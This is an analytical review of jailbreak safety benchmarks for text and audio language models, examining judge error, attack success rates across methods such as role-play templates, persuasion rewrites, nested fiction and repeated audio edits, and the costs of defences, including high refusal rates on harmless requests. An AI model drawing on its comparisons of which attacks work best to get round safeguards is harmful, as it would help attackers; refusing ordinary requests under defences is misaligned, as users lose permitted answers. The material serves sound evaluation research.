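Maple and colleagues built their judge from several language models. It checks for a refusal, decodes the answer if necessary, and then gives the answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harm as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. In most categories, the judge labels an answer unsafe if either score is 2. It missed 16.4 per cent of the answers that humans had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9 per cent of those they had labelled safe.

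With those error rates, the judge would label at least 37.9 per cent of answers unsafe, even if none were unsafe. But the benchmark's reported rate under attack was 18.65 per cent. The formula then gives a true rate of minus 42 per cent, which is impossible, so the judge's error rates on the benchmark's answers must have been different.

The 859 labelled answers came from only 15 requests, put through ten attacks and sent to twelve systems. They may have contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Either way, nobody can use the measured error rates to correct the published results. The human labels are also less secure than they seem, because one person labelled 819 of the answers. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88.

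### The gap between plain and attacked requests

MLCommons sends each request to the model twice, once as written and once after an attack. It calls the difference the Resilience Gap:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate on plain requests} - \text{safe rate on attacked requests}.$$

Version 1.0 tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven harm categories. Maple and colleagues ran twelve attacks and dropped one because the judge could not handle its output. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08 per cent of plain requests and 18.65 per cent of attacked ones.

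Taking the difference between the rates for plain and attacked requests removes the judge's errors only if they are the same for both. Suppose 7 per cent of answers are unsafe with or without an attack, and the judge catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 4 per cent of the safe answers to plain requests and 12 per cent of the safe answers to attacked ones, the reported rates are 10.7 and 18.2 per cent. That is close to the published result, even though the attack has not changed the models' behaviour. The example is invented, but Maple and colleagues say answers to attacked requests are harder to judge, so some increase of this kind is plausible.

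The average also combines very different models. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies a mean close to zero for the five larger ones. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected the attacks or failed to interpret the altered requests, or that the judge may have failed to interpret the answers.

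A real attacker would not face a negative gap, because anyone can send the plain request. They also would not use all eleven attacks equally. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7 per cent of the time, and attacks that impose an output format did so 32.8 per cent of the time. The rates for encodings, direct overrides and small perturbations were all below 15 per cent. As with text classifiers, a worst-case score would count a request as broken if any version of it, plain or attacked, gets an unsafe answer.

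The attacks were also static. Maple and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on about 15 development requests against three models, then used them throughout. One of those three, a Qwen model, was mistakenly included among the eight models tested.

The results do not show whether models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since an earlier edition. MLCommons reported that all 39 models in that edition did worse under attack than in their safety ratings, and the gap for text models was 19.8 points.

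### Nineteen judges and the same answers

Another judge might have given quite different results. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used *TeleAI-Safety*, a framework that combines 342 harmful requests, 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judges, on 14 models. In one experiment, they attacked Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and had all 19 judges score the results. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for six of the judges. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, DeepInception hides it in nested fiction, and AutoDAN evolves a prompt by repeated mutation.

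| Judge | PAIR | GCG | DeepInception | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 56 | 81 | 50 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 94 | 91 | 84 | 50 |
| HarmBench classifier | 18 | 67 | 79 | 50 |
| Matching of opening words | 59 | 0 | 63 | 49 |
| RADAR | 2 | 11 | 16 | 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

The choice of judge changes the attacks' ranking as well as their scores. PAIR scores much higher than GCG when GPT-5 is the judge, but much lower when the HarmBench classifier is. A researcher could therefore present either attack as the better one by choosing the judge, even with the same set of answers.

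Some of the disagreement between judges comes from different standards rather than error. Under the MLCommons rules, an answer can be unsafe because it endorses the harm, even if it contains nothing useful. StrongREJECT, another benchmark, also scores how specific and convincing the answer is, so a vague but willing answer gets a low score. A tester would have to decide which standard applies before comparing these judges.

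In the AutoDAN column, all 19 judges put the attack success rate between 49 and 51 per cent, even ShieldGemma, which finds almost no successful attacks in the other three columns. A fault in how the pipeline stored or scored these answers is more likely than such close agreement between judges with different standards.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the field needs judges that reach a consensus, and they propose their own method, RADAR, in which several models debate each answer. RADAR counts far fewer successes than most of the other judges, but determining whether it is more accurate would require comparing the judges with human labels for the same answers, not just with one another.

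Averaging the judges' scores does not solve the problem either. The attack success rates they publish for undefended Vicuna match the means over the 19 judges. GCG's 58 per cent, for example, is the mean of scores ranging from 0 to 95 per cent.

### Defence scores without a measure of usefulness

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also ran the 19 attacks against Vicuna-7B with each of the 29 defences. They single out RA-LLM, which checks whether the model still accepts a request after parts of it are removed, and ICD, which adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt. The averages in this table come from their results for individual attacks and, like the other figures, are percentages.

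| Defence | Average attack success rate | Rate for the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 78 |
| RA-LLM | 13 | 52 |
| ICD | 15 | 53 |
| Backdoor Alignment | 16 | 43 |
| Perplexity filter | 27 | 63 |

RA-LLM and ICD have low average attack success rates, but the most effective attack against each still succeeds about half the time. Backdoor Alignment, which trains the model to behave safely when a hidden phrase is present, has the lowest worst-case rate of the 29 defences in these tests, at 43 per cent. Its true worst case is higher, because an attacker can try several attacks on the same request and none of the 19 attacks tested was redesigned for the defence.

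The perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model finds improbable. It lowers the attack success rate of GCG, which produces strings that look like gibberish, from 58 to 3 per cent. It is much less effective against Morpheus, the *TeleAI-Safety* team's own conversational attack, which writes fluent text. The results table in *TeleAI-Safety* gives Morpheus a success rate of 55 per cent against this filter. The paper's discussion gives 33 per cent, which is the table's figure for the attack in the next column.

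According to the abstract, the paper also reports findings on the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but attack success rate is the only metric in the description of the experiments. The defence results therefore cannot show whether RA-LLM and ICD block attacks selectively or make the model refuse more requests of all kinds.

Any measure of usefulness depends on which harmless requests the tester chooses. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, used 1,120 ordinary questions from Quora. These can show whether a defence disrupts everyday use, but few are likely to resemble an attack. AdversariaLLM includes two harder sets of safe prompts that look harmful, XSTest (250 prompts) and OR-Bench-Hard (1,000). A model with a given defence could refuse almost none of the Quora questions but many of the prompts in either of these sets.

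Maple and colleagues point out the related problem that developers can train a model to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse any request written that way, even a harmless one. This improves the model's score under attack, and testing it with ordinary questions would not reveal these unnecessary refusals. A fairer test would apply the same attacks to harmless requests too.

### Lists of harm that do not match

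The score depends on the list of harmful requests as well as on the attack. HarmBench sorts its requests into seven subject categories, JailbreakBench into ten and TeleAI-Safety into twelve, while AdvBench, an older set of 520 requests, has no categories. The reported size of HarmBench also varies between papers. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) gives 510 requests, whereas *AdversariaLLM* gives 520, the size of AdvBench.

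The mix of categories in a test can considerably change the overall rate of unsafe answers. On plain requests, the models in the MLCommons test gave unsafe answers to 1.56 per cent of requests about violent crime and 20.31 per cent of requests for sexual content. If a test had nine requests about violent crime for every one for sexual content, the overall rate would be 3.4 per cent. With the proportions reversed, it would be 18.4 per cent.

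Benchmarks that share the same categories can still have different proportions of prompts in each. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, sorts the 343 prompts of its AfriJail set into JailbreakBench's ten categories, with 115 in physical harm and three in economic harm. With one answer per prompt, the score for economic harm can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. The imbalance reflects the local situations the annotators wrote about, so it is reasonable for the benchmark's purpose, but it makes the overall score hard to compare with JailbreakBench's.

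Merging the lists does not remove these differences. *AlcaTRAz* combined the 100 requests of JailbreakBench with the 520 of AdvBench and used a language model to assign the missing categories. The merged set has 14 categories, and the model labelled 84 per cent of the requests, so any errors it made will affect the results for individual categories. The set contains all 620 requests, so the merge removed no duplicates. *AlcaTRAz* then added 500 cybersecurity prompts in ten more categories, which made computer crime by far the most common subject.

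Chen, Zhao and colleagues built TeleAI-Safety from four sets of requests, including HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, removing overlapping requests and keeping only those that leading models consistently refused when asked plainly. MLCommons instead kept a request only if at least two of twelve systems had given an unsafe answer to it. An unsafe answer in TeleAI-Safety is therefore more likely to be caused by the attack, while in MLCommons some models would have given one anyway. The two attack success rates measure different things even where the requests cover the same subject.

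### Attacks that the suites leave out

All these suites test whether a model will produce harmful text, only one of the things an attacker might want. To find out what public benchmarks miss, Iyer and colleagues used a language model to extract attacks from 932 research papers. After merging different names for the same method (GCG alone had 29), they had 2,521 distinct attacks. They sorted these into 507 types and placed the types in a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's goals, which are harmful output, control of the model's tools, theft of information and disruption of the service. The six columns are the kinds of defence an attack gets around.

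They then read the documentation of six benchmarks and marked the cells that each one tests. HarmBench covers four cells, all in the row for harmful output, though it covers two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test indirect prompt injection against models that use tools, cover two more. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add none. Together the six benchmarks reach at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25 per cent.

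InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells of the grid, although Iyer and colleagues state that their three main benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two. The grid also lists one of the shared cells, theft of information through indirect injection, as absent from the research literature, even though these two published benchmarks test it. Assignments to single cells are therefore uncertain. When a second language model reclassified 200 of the attacks, it chose the same cell for 80.5 per cent of them.

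The 25 per cent figure also depends on giving every cell equal weight. The benchmarks cover about 80 per cent of the 507 attack types, because most of those types are designed to produce harmful output. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since a cell may contain few attacks only because researchers have neglected it. Neither figure measures how thoroughly a benchmark tests the cells it covers. For example, HarmBench is counted as covering attacks through images or sound, but testing spoken requests properly requires a separate benchmark.

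The firmest result, which holds however the benchmarks are counted, is that none of the six tests attacks that disrupt a service. One such published attack made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A judge that reads only the final answer would record that attack as a failure. To detect it, a benchmark would also have to measure the token use and delay of each response.

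## JALMBench and the same requests in text and speech

An audio language model can receive a harmful request as text or speech, and training it to refuse such requests in one form may not make it refuse them in the other. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave twelve of these models the same requests in both forms. They collected requests from four benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and MM-SafetyBench), removed duplicates and harmless items, and kept 246. They used Google's speech synthesiser to produce the spoken versions in a neutral voice with an American accent.

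Ten of the models have downloadable weights and range from SpeechGPT, released in 2023, to VITA-1.5, released in 2025. The other two, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are commercial. JALMBench also includes five defences, of which three add a safety instruction to the prompt and two filter the answers. GPT-4o judges each answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as a successful attack.

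Four of the eight attacks come from work on text models, and Peng and colleagues converted the attack prompts to speech. Other researchers designed the remaining four for audio models. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the twelve models, in per cent.

| Attack | Attempts per request | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 1 | 17.0 | 21.5 |
| Nested fiction (DI) | 1 | 36.8 | 21.8 |
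| Role-play template (DAN) | 1 | 33.2 | 22.8 |
| Examples of harmful answers (ICA) | 3 | 15.6 | 42.3 |
| Persuasive rewrites (PAP) | 40 | 86.3 | 90.4 |
| Request split between text and speech (SSJ) | 1 | | 45.4 |
| Single audio edits (AMSE) | 18 | | 54.2 |
| Random mixtures of audio edits (BoN) | 600 | | 88.9 |
| Repeated rewriting (AdvWave) | up to 30 | | 96.2 |

AdvWave has the highest success rate, at 96.2 per cent. In the version Peng and colleagues ran on all twelve models, a language model rewords the request after each failure and a synthesiser reads out the new wording. They take the result as evidence that safety training fails when an attacker manipulates the sound signal, but this version changes the words instead. Another version, which has full access to the model and alters the sound, succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time on three models, compared with an average of 93.3 per cent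 for the rewording version on the same three. Peng and colleagues did not also send the reworded requests as text, so speech may have contributed nothing to the 96.2 per cent rate.

### Plain requests in two forms

Without an attack, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0 per cent of typed requests and 21.5 per cent of spoken ones. The gap is much smaller for most individual models and much larger for a few. The last column of this table gives accuracy on a set of spoken quiz questions.

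| Model | Harmful answers, text (%) | Harmful answers, audio (%) | Spoken quiz accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 58.9 | 27.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6 | 41.5 | 29.9 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1 | 27.2 | 9.7 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8 | 20.7 | 3.3 |
| SALMONN | 38.2 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7 | 19.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 | 7.3 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8 | 3.3 | 88.6 |

Without LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, the other ten models average 18.2 per cent in text and 15.8 per cent in audio, so text becomes the more dangerous form. Spirit LM and SpeechGPT cause that reversal. In each of the remaining eight models, audio is higher by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and a single request accounts for 0.4 points. GPT-4o-Audio, for example, gave harmful answers to two typed requests and eight spoken ones.

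The text condition also differs between models. Six models, including LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, require some audio, so Peng and colleagues added a second of silence to the typed requests. They do not report whether the silence changes a model's answers. They could check by adding the same silence for models that don't require audio.

Nested fiction and role-play attacks work less well in speech than in text, while attacks that give examples of harmful answers work far better. The success rate of the example attacks falls from 30.9 per cent with one spoken example to 10.6 per cent with three. However, the recordings with three examples last five and a half minutes on average, which is longer than many of the models can process. A model can therefore appear to resist the attack when it has only failed to process the whole recording.

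### When a model cannot follow the speech

A model that mishears a request will probably give an irrelevant answer, which the judge will count as safe. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is why SpeechGPT and Spirit LM look safer in audio, and point to the models' results on a quiz of 455 spoken multiple-choice questions.

The quiz is weak evidence for this. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, and a model that scores 3.3 per cent must often fail to name any option. SALMONN scores even lower than SpeechGPT, yet its rate of harmful answers is almost the same in text and audio. When the persuasion attack had 40 spoken attempts, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave harmful answers to 93.1 and 89.8 per cent of requests, slightly more than in text, so they evidently understand a good deal of speech. Mishearing may explain part of their lower rates for plain requests,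 but the quiz can't show how much.

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, use a control that separates misunderstanding from refusal. For each input, they ask the model a separate, harmless question about what it perceives. Five language models compare the description with the original text and vote on whether the model understood. Pan and colleagues then calculate both safety scores from the understood inputs alone:

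$$\text{conditional attack success rate} = \frac{\text{understood and answered harmfully}}{\text{understood}},$$

$$\text{conditional refusal rate} = \frac{\text{understood and refused}}{\text{understood}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a model is given 100 harmful requests in speech, understands 40 and answers 20 of those harmfully. Its ordinary attack success rate is 20 per cent, and its conditional rate, which counts only the requests it understood, is 50 per cent. If it understands all 100 requests in text and answers 40 harmfully, both text rates are 40 per cent. Speech then looks half as dangerous as text by the ordinary rate but more dangerous by the conditional rate.

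This control can introduce errors. The requests a model understands in speech may be simpler than the rest, so a fair comparison would use only those it understands in both text and speech. A cautious model might also refuse to describe a harmful recording, and the voters could mistake the refusal for a failure to understand.

Pan and colleagues found a large gap between text and speech that misunderstanding does not explain. MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model, gave harmful answers to 15.6 per cent of the text inputs it understood. When synthesised speech carried the harmful content alongside a typed instruction, that rate was 49.8 per cent, and the refusal rate fell from 66.5 to 38.7 per cent.

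JALMBench could apply a similar control by asking each model to repeat the 246 requests. It would also need to count refusals separately from irrelevant answers.

### Accents and languages

Peng and colleagues also had the synthesiser read the requests in other accents. The average attack success rate was 22.1 per cent with both American and British accents, 23.8 with an Australian one and 24.5 with an Indian one. They write in the introduction that accents from outside the US tend to raise the rate, but conclude in their analysis that accent makes little difference. The averages support the latter, since keeping the American accent and changing only to a male or female voice gave 23.5 or 23.4 per cent. Recordings by six human speakers averaged 21.5 per cent, so the synthetic voice does not seem to distort the results much.

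Individual models are less consistent. The British accent raised Spirit LM's rate from 27.2 to 39.8 per cent and lowered SALMONN's from 38.6 to 19.1 per cent. These changes nearly cancel out in the average.

Language has a larger effect. The average fell to 18.9 per cent in Chinese and 6.5 per cent in Russian, which Peng and colleagues attribute to a lack of training data in languages other than English. If so, the models misunderstood the requests and were not safer. The two commercial models did worse in some of these languages. In Arabic, GPT-4o-Audio's rate rose from 3.3 to 7.7 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 5.7 to 12.6 per cent.

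### Two ways of encoding sound

Audio language models process sound in two main ways. With continuous encoding, a speech network such as Whisper's turns each stretch of sound into a list of numbers, which the language model receives alongside the text. With token-based encoding, the system converts sound into symbols from a fixed set, which the language model processes like pieces of words. Each symbol in GLM-4-Voice represents 0.08 seconds of sound.

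Peng and colleagues argue that token-based encoding carries safety training over to speech more reliably, especially if the model trains on mixed sequences of text and audio. They compared the internal states of three models. In LLaMA-Omni, which uses continuous encoding, harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters when typed but a single cluster when spoken. In GLM-4-Voice, the clusters for text and audio overlapped, and attack success rates for the two were almost equal, at 18.7 and 19.5 per cent.

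The third model, Qwen2-Audio, weakens the argument because it uses continuous encoding but has a smaller gap than GLM-4-Voice and lower rates in both text and speech. *JALMBench* also reports inconsistent rates for GLM-4-Voice on plain spoken requests, with 19.5 per cent in the attack results and 26.4 per cent in the accent results. Using the second figure widens that model's gap from 0.8 to 7.7 points.

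Results from the other nine models also give little support to encoding as the explanation. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM use tokens and have large gaps in the opposite direction. Five of the seven downloadable models with continuous encoding have gaps of 3.2 points or less. LLaMA-Omni and DiVA both combine a Whisper large-v3 encoder with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or 3.1 model, but their gaps are 49.3 and 2.4 points respectively, so differences in training are a more likely explanation than the encoding.

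### One attempt against 40 or 600

The persuasion attack succeeds on a request if any of its 40 rewrites works, and the random audio edits succeed if any of 600 recordings works. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of working, the success rate is 2 per cent after one attempt, 55 per cent after 40 and more than 99.99 per cent after 600.

A fair baseline would give the plain request as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B Chat, using 160 requests from an earlier study. That study reported a 31 per cent success rate with one answer per request, and 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each plain request at a high temperature, 83 per cent of the requests got at least one answer that their judge classified as harmful. The two teams used different judges,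 but repetition alone may have been nearly as effective as the best jailbreak.

Peng and colleagues would have to change their settings to run such a baseline. Their models always choose the most probable next token, so an unchanged recording should get nearly the same answer every time. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the random-edit attack, attributes success at temperature zero mainly to the edits and only slightly to numerical noise.

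The calculation with a 2 per cent chance also assumes that all requests are equally easy to break. If request $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ per attempt, the success rate over $n$ requests after $k$ attempts is

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

The average chance is 2 per cent in every row of this invented table, but the results after 40 and 600 attempts differ widely.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 40 attempts | 600 attempts |
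|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 55% | over 99.99% |
| 10% for one request in five, zero for the rest | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% for one request in fifty, zero for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

JALMBench's results suggest that some requests are easier to break than others. The random edits broke 88.9 per cent of requests within 600 attempts. If every request had the same chance of breaking on each attempt, successful attacks would have needed about 200 attempts on average. The reported average is 57.7, so many requests must break early while others remain unbroken after hundreds of attempts. The attempts are also not independent because edits of one recording resemble each other and AdvWave bases each rewrite on the previous answers.

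### What a curve shows that one score does not

Plotting $S(k)$ against $k$ lets readers compare attacks at the same number of attempts, and their ranking may change as $k$ increases. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that made random changes to the text did worse than the other with one attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

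Long curves are expensive to measure, so Feng, Liu and colleagues estimate the later part from the earlier part. They assume that the chances $p_i$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of unbroken requests then falls approximately as a power of the number of attempts:

$$1 - S(k) \approx \big(1 - S(k_0)\big)\left(\frac{k_0}{k}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $k_0$ is the number of attempts already made. The exponent $\alpha$ is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. For example, if 40 per cent of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, about 20 per cent should remain after 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method.

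Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and finds that the exponent drifts as attempts increase. He separates variation between requests, between altered versions of one request, and between repeated answers to one version. If $p_{i,v}$ is the chance that version $v$ of request $i$ gets a harmful answer, the success rate with $V$ random versions and $M$ answers to each is

$$S(V,M) = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\Big[\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{v}\,(1-p_{i,v})^{M}\Big)^{V}\Big].$$

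With JALMBench's settings, $p_{i,v}$ is close to 0 or 1, so extra answers to the same recording add almost nothing. At higher temperatures, extra answers can add a lot, so "600 attempts" is ambiguous unless the tester reports $V$ and $M$ separately. Biroli tested text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Neither he nor Feng, Liu and colleagues fitted their curves to JALMBench's audio results.

### The judge's agreement with people

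Two graduate students checked 180 of the judge's verdicts, and a third person settled their disagreements. The final human labels and the judge's verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed on three answers, all of which the judge labelled harmful and the people labelled safe.

The sample is smaller than its description implies. Peng and colleagues say they took one success and one failure for each of twelve models under nine conditions, which would make 216 answers, but they report a false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent, or three in 180. If the judge had called half the sample harmful, three of those roughly 90 verdicts were wrong, or 3.3 per cent.

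Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time, it would record at least one false success in 600 attempts for 45 per cent of the requests that the attack had never broken. A check of 180 answers is too small to rule out that error rate.

Another problem with AdvWave is that GPT-4o both scores its attempts and guides the rewriting, so the search may find answers that GPT-4o wrongly scores as harmful. Peng and colleagues had two other language models judge 1,080 answers and found strong agreement with GPT-4o (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.913), but they report no separate figure for AdvWave.

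### Newer voice models

In most later tests, newer models refuse plain spoken requests but remain vulnerable to attacks. *Beyond Text* (2025) reports attack success rates near zero for most kinds of plain spoken request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-Audio. The exceptions were requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which succeeded 19 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25 per cent with GPT-4o-Audio.

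*The Alignment Curse* (2026) covers newer multimodal models, including Qwen3-Omni. Plain requests rarely succeeded in text or audio. Text attacks read aloud did as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. This contradicts Peng and colleagues' conclusion that attacks designed for audio are generally stronger. Their conclusion rests partly on unequal numbers of attempts and on AdvWave, which rewrites text.

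Pan and colleagues test models including Gemini 3 Pro on harmful requests in different forms, without jailbreaks. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.8 per cent of the inputs it understood when they came in a single form, such as text or speech alone, and to 27.5 per cent when they combined sound, pictures and text. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with noisy speech and a typed instruction, at 50.8 per cent.

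In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1 per cent of the time. This rate isn't directly comparable with JALMBench's 21.5 per cent, because the models, requests and judge all differ. When the attacker could try several accents, languages, emotions, ages and speaking speeds and needed only one to work, the rate rose to 45.8 per cent. JALMBench found that accent had a small effect on average, which is compatible with this result because an attacker can keep changing the voice until the model complies.

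## What defences for spoken requests cost in refusals and delay

Developers can protect an audio language model by checking each request before it reaches the model, or by making the model refuse more often. Either defence leaves some harmless requests unanswered and sometimes makes ordinary users wait longer. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, the National Taiwan University study that raised the success rate of spoken requests to 45.8 per cent by varying the voice, also measured these effects.

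### An input guard and a defensive prompt

Feng and colleagues gave the same ten open models 100 harmless spoken requests in addition to the 100 harmful ones from JailbreakBench. The harmless requests can touch on sensitive subjects, such as a story whose main character uses heroin.

Three of the five attacks reword the request. The literal attack adds orders to override the model's rules, narrative framing gives the model a role to play, and content dilution surrounds the request with unrelated tasks. The other two each try 20 recordings per request and succeed if any of them works. The acoustic search varies the voice and language, while the signal search edits the recording with effects such as noise, echo and pitch changes.

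The first defence is VoiceSHIELD-Small, an input guard that classifies the audio and answers blocked requests with a fixed refusal. The second is a defensive prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. This prompt is similar to the safety instructions in JALMBench.

The benign refusal rate measures what a defence costs in lost answers:

$$\text{benign refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{harmless requests made}}.$$

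These are the results averaged over the ten models, in per cent. Lower is better in every row.

| | No defence | Input guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Literal attack | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrative framing | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Content dilution | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Acoustic search | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Signal search | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
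| Published "Attack Avg" | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Average of the five attacks | 28.0 | 19.0 | 7.7 |
| Benign refusal rate | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The defensive prompt cuts the published average from 24.5 to 6.4 per cent but raises the benign refusal rate from 17.1 to 46.1 per cent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, spread evenly over the five kinds, the prompt would prevent about 20 harmful answers and cause about 2,870 extra refusals. Real users would probably see fewer extra refusals, because most everyday requests are less sensitive than JailbreakBench's harmless ones.

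Feng and colleagues measured the benign refusal rate on plain requests in a neutral voice, so it doesn't show how often the defended systems refuse harmless requests from people with strong accents or noisy microphones. It also doesn't measure the quality of the answers users do get.

### What the average conceals

The published average covers six conditions, including the plain request, as a caption in the study's appendix confirms. Leaving out the plain request raises the three averages to 28.0, 19.0 and 7.7 per cent. The relative benefit of each defence barely changes, but the remaining risk is higher than in the published figures.

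A bigger problem, as with the MLCommons average, is that an attacker would favour whichever attack works best. The guard lowers the average by about a third, mostly by stopping the literal attack and more than half of the narrative-framing attacks that would otherwise succeed. But it lowers the success rate of the strongest attack, the acoustic search, only from 45.8 to 44.1 per cent, so it would barely hinder an attacker who can make 20 attempts.

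The strongest attack also differs between models. If the attacker picks the most successful of the five for each model and defence, the success rate averages 52.8 per cent with no defence, 44.3 per cent with the guard and 18.7 per cent with the prompt. The last figure is nearly twice the prompt's worst result in the table, 9.8 per cent. Even 18.7 per cent understates the success rate of an attacker who can try all five attacks on the same request, but Feng and colleagues don't report for how many requests at least one attack succeeded.

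Some models are easier to attack with the defensive prompt than without it. With the prompt, the success rate of content dilution against Voxtral Small rose from 39 to 50 per cent, and that of the acoustic search against MOSS-Audio 4B rose from 12 to 22 per cent. Voxtral's chat format has no place for standing instructions, so Feng and colleagues put the prompt in the user's message, which may have weakened it.

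The apparent choice between a low-overhead guard and a strong prompt also does not hold for individual models. This table gives both scores as percentages, with attack success rate averaged over all six conditions.

| Model | Attack success, guard | Attack success, prompt | Benign refusals, none | Benign refusals, guard | Benign refusals, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDashengLM 7B | 21.3 | 10.7 | 5 | 22 | 14 |
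| Fun-Audio-Chat 8B | 12.5 | 4.3 | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 15.3 | 1.7 | 24 | 33 | 62 |
| Voxtral Small | 31.3 | 17.2 | 1 | 14 | 51 |

For MiDashengLM, the prompt is better on both measures. For Fun-Audio-Chat, it is much safer and equal on the other measure. The trade-off seen in the averages applies only to models such as Phi-4 and Voxtral Small.

### Why the guard did worse than its developers reported

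*VoiceSHIELD-Small*, by the guard's developers Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), reports that the guard caught 97.67 per cent of malicious clips and wrongly flagged 0.15 per cent of safe ones. In the Taiwanese study, it wrongly blocked a much larger share of requests. Voxtral Small refused one of the 100 harmless requests without the guard and 14 with it, so the guard must have blocked 13 or 14.

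The guard also missed most of the plain harmful requests. With the guard in place, all ten models rejected the same 87 of the 200 plain requests, and the guard itself blocked 40 of those (46 per cent). If 13 or 14 of the 40 were harmless, the guard blocked only 26 or 27 of the 100 harmful requests.

These counts are approximate. The guard makes the same decision whichever model it protects, but 14 blocked requests cannot fully explain the 17-point rise in three models' benign refusal rates. The models' answers or the judge's verdicts must therefore have varied by a few points between runs.

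The difference in test data probably explains the gap. Ranjan and colleagues recorded actors in a studio. Their safe clips include requests for the weather or a timer, which are easy to tell from an attack. Their malicious clips are mainly attempts to override instructions, bypass safeguards or extract passwords. JailbreakBench's harmful requests often ask for dangerous content in ordinary language. The literal attack adds override language like that the guard learned to detect, which may be why the guard stops nearly all literal attacks but misses most plain requests.

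The acoustic search also exploits the guard's training, which used only English clips. Ranjan and colleagues warn that the guard will not work reliably in other languages, and only 283 of the search's 2,000 recordings were in English. The attacker needs just one of the 20 versions of a request to get past both the guard and the model.

### Preparation time and waiting time

Feng and colleagues split the time an attack takes into offline latency, spent preparing the audio, and online latency, from sending the request to judging the answer. The times below are in seconds per harmful request, without a defence. The last column is the total divided by the attack success rate.

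| Attack | Preparation | Request and judging | Total | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 47 |
| Literal | 6.3 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 61 |
| Narrative framing | 5.2 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 32 |
| Content dilution | 5.9 | 5.3 | 11.2 | 68 |
| Acoustic search | 43.5 | 31.4 | 74.8 | 163 |
| Signal search | 33.5 | 25.0 | 58.5 | 262 |

Narrative framing is the fastest way to get harmful answers in bulk, followed by sending plain requests. Someone who wants the answer to one particular request may still prefer the acoustic search, since 75 seconds is not much of a deterrent. An attacker can also prepare the recordings once and use them against several models, so only the request time is repeated for each model.

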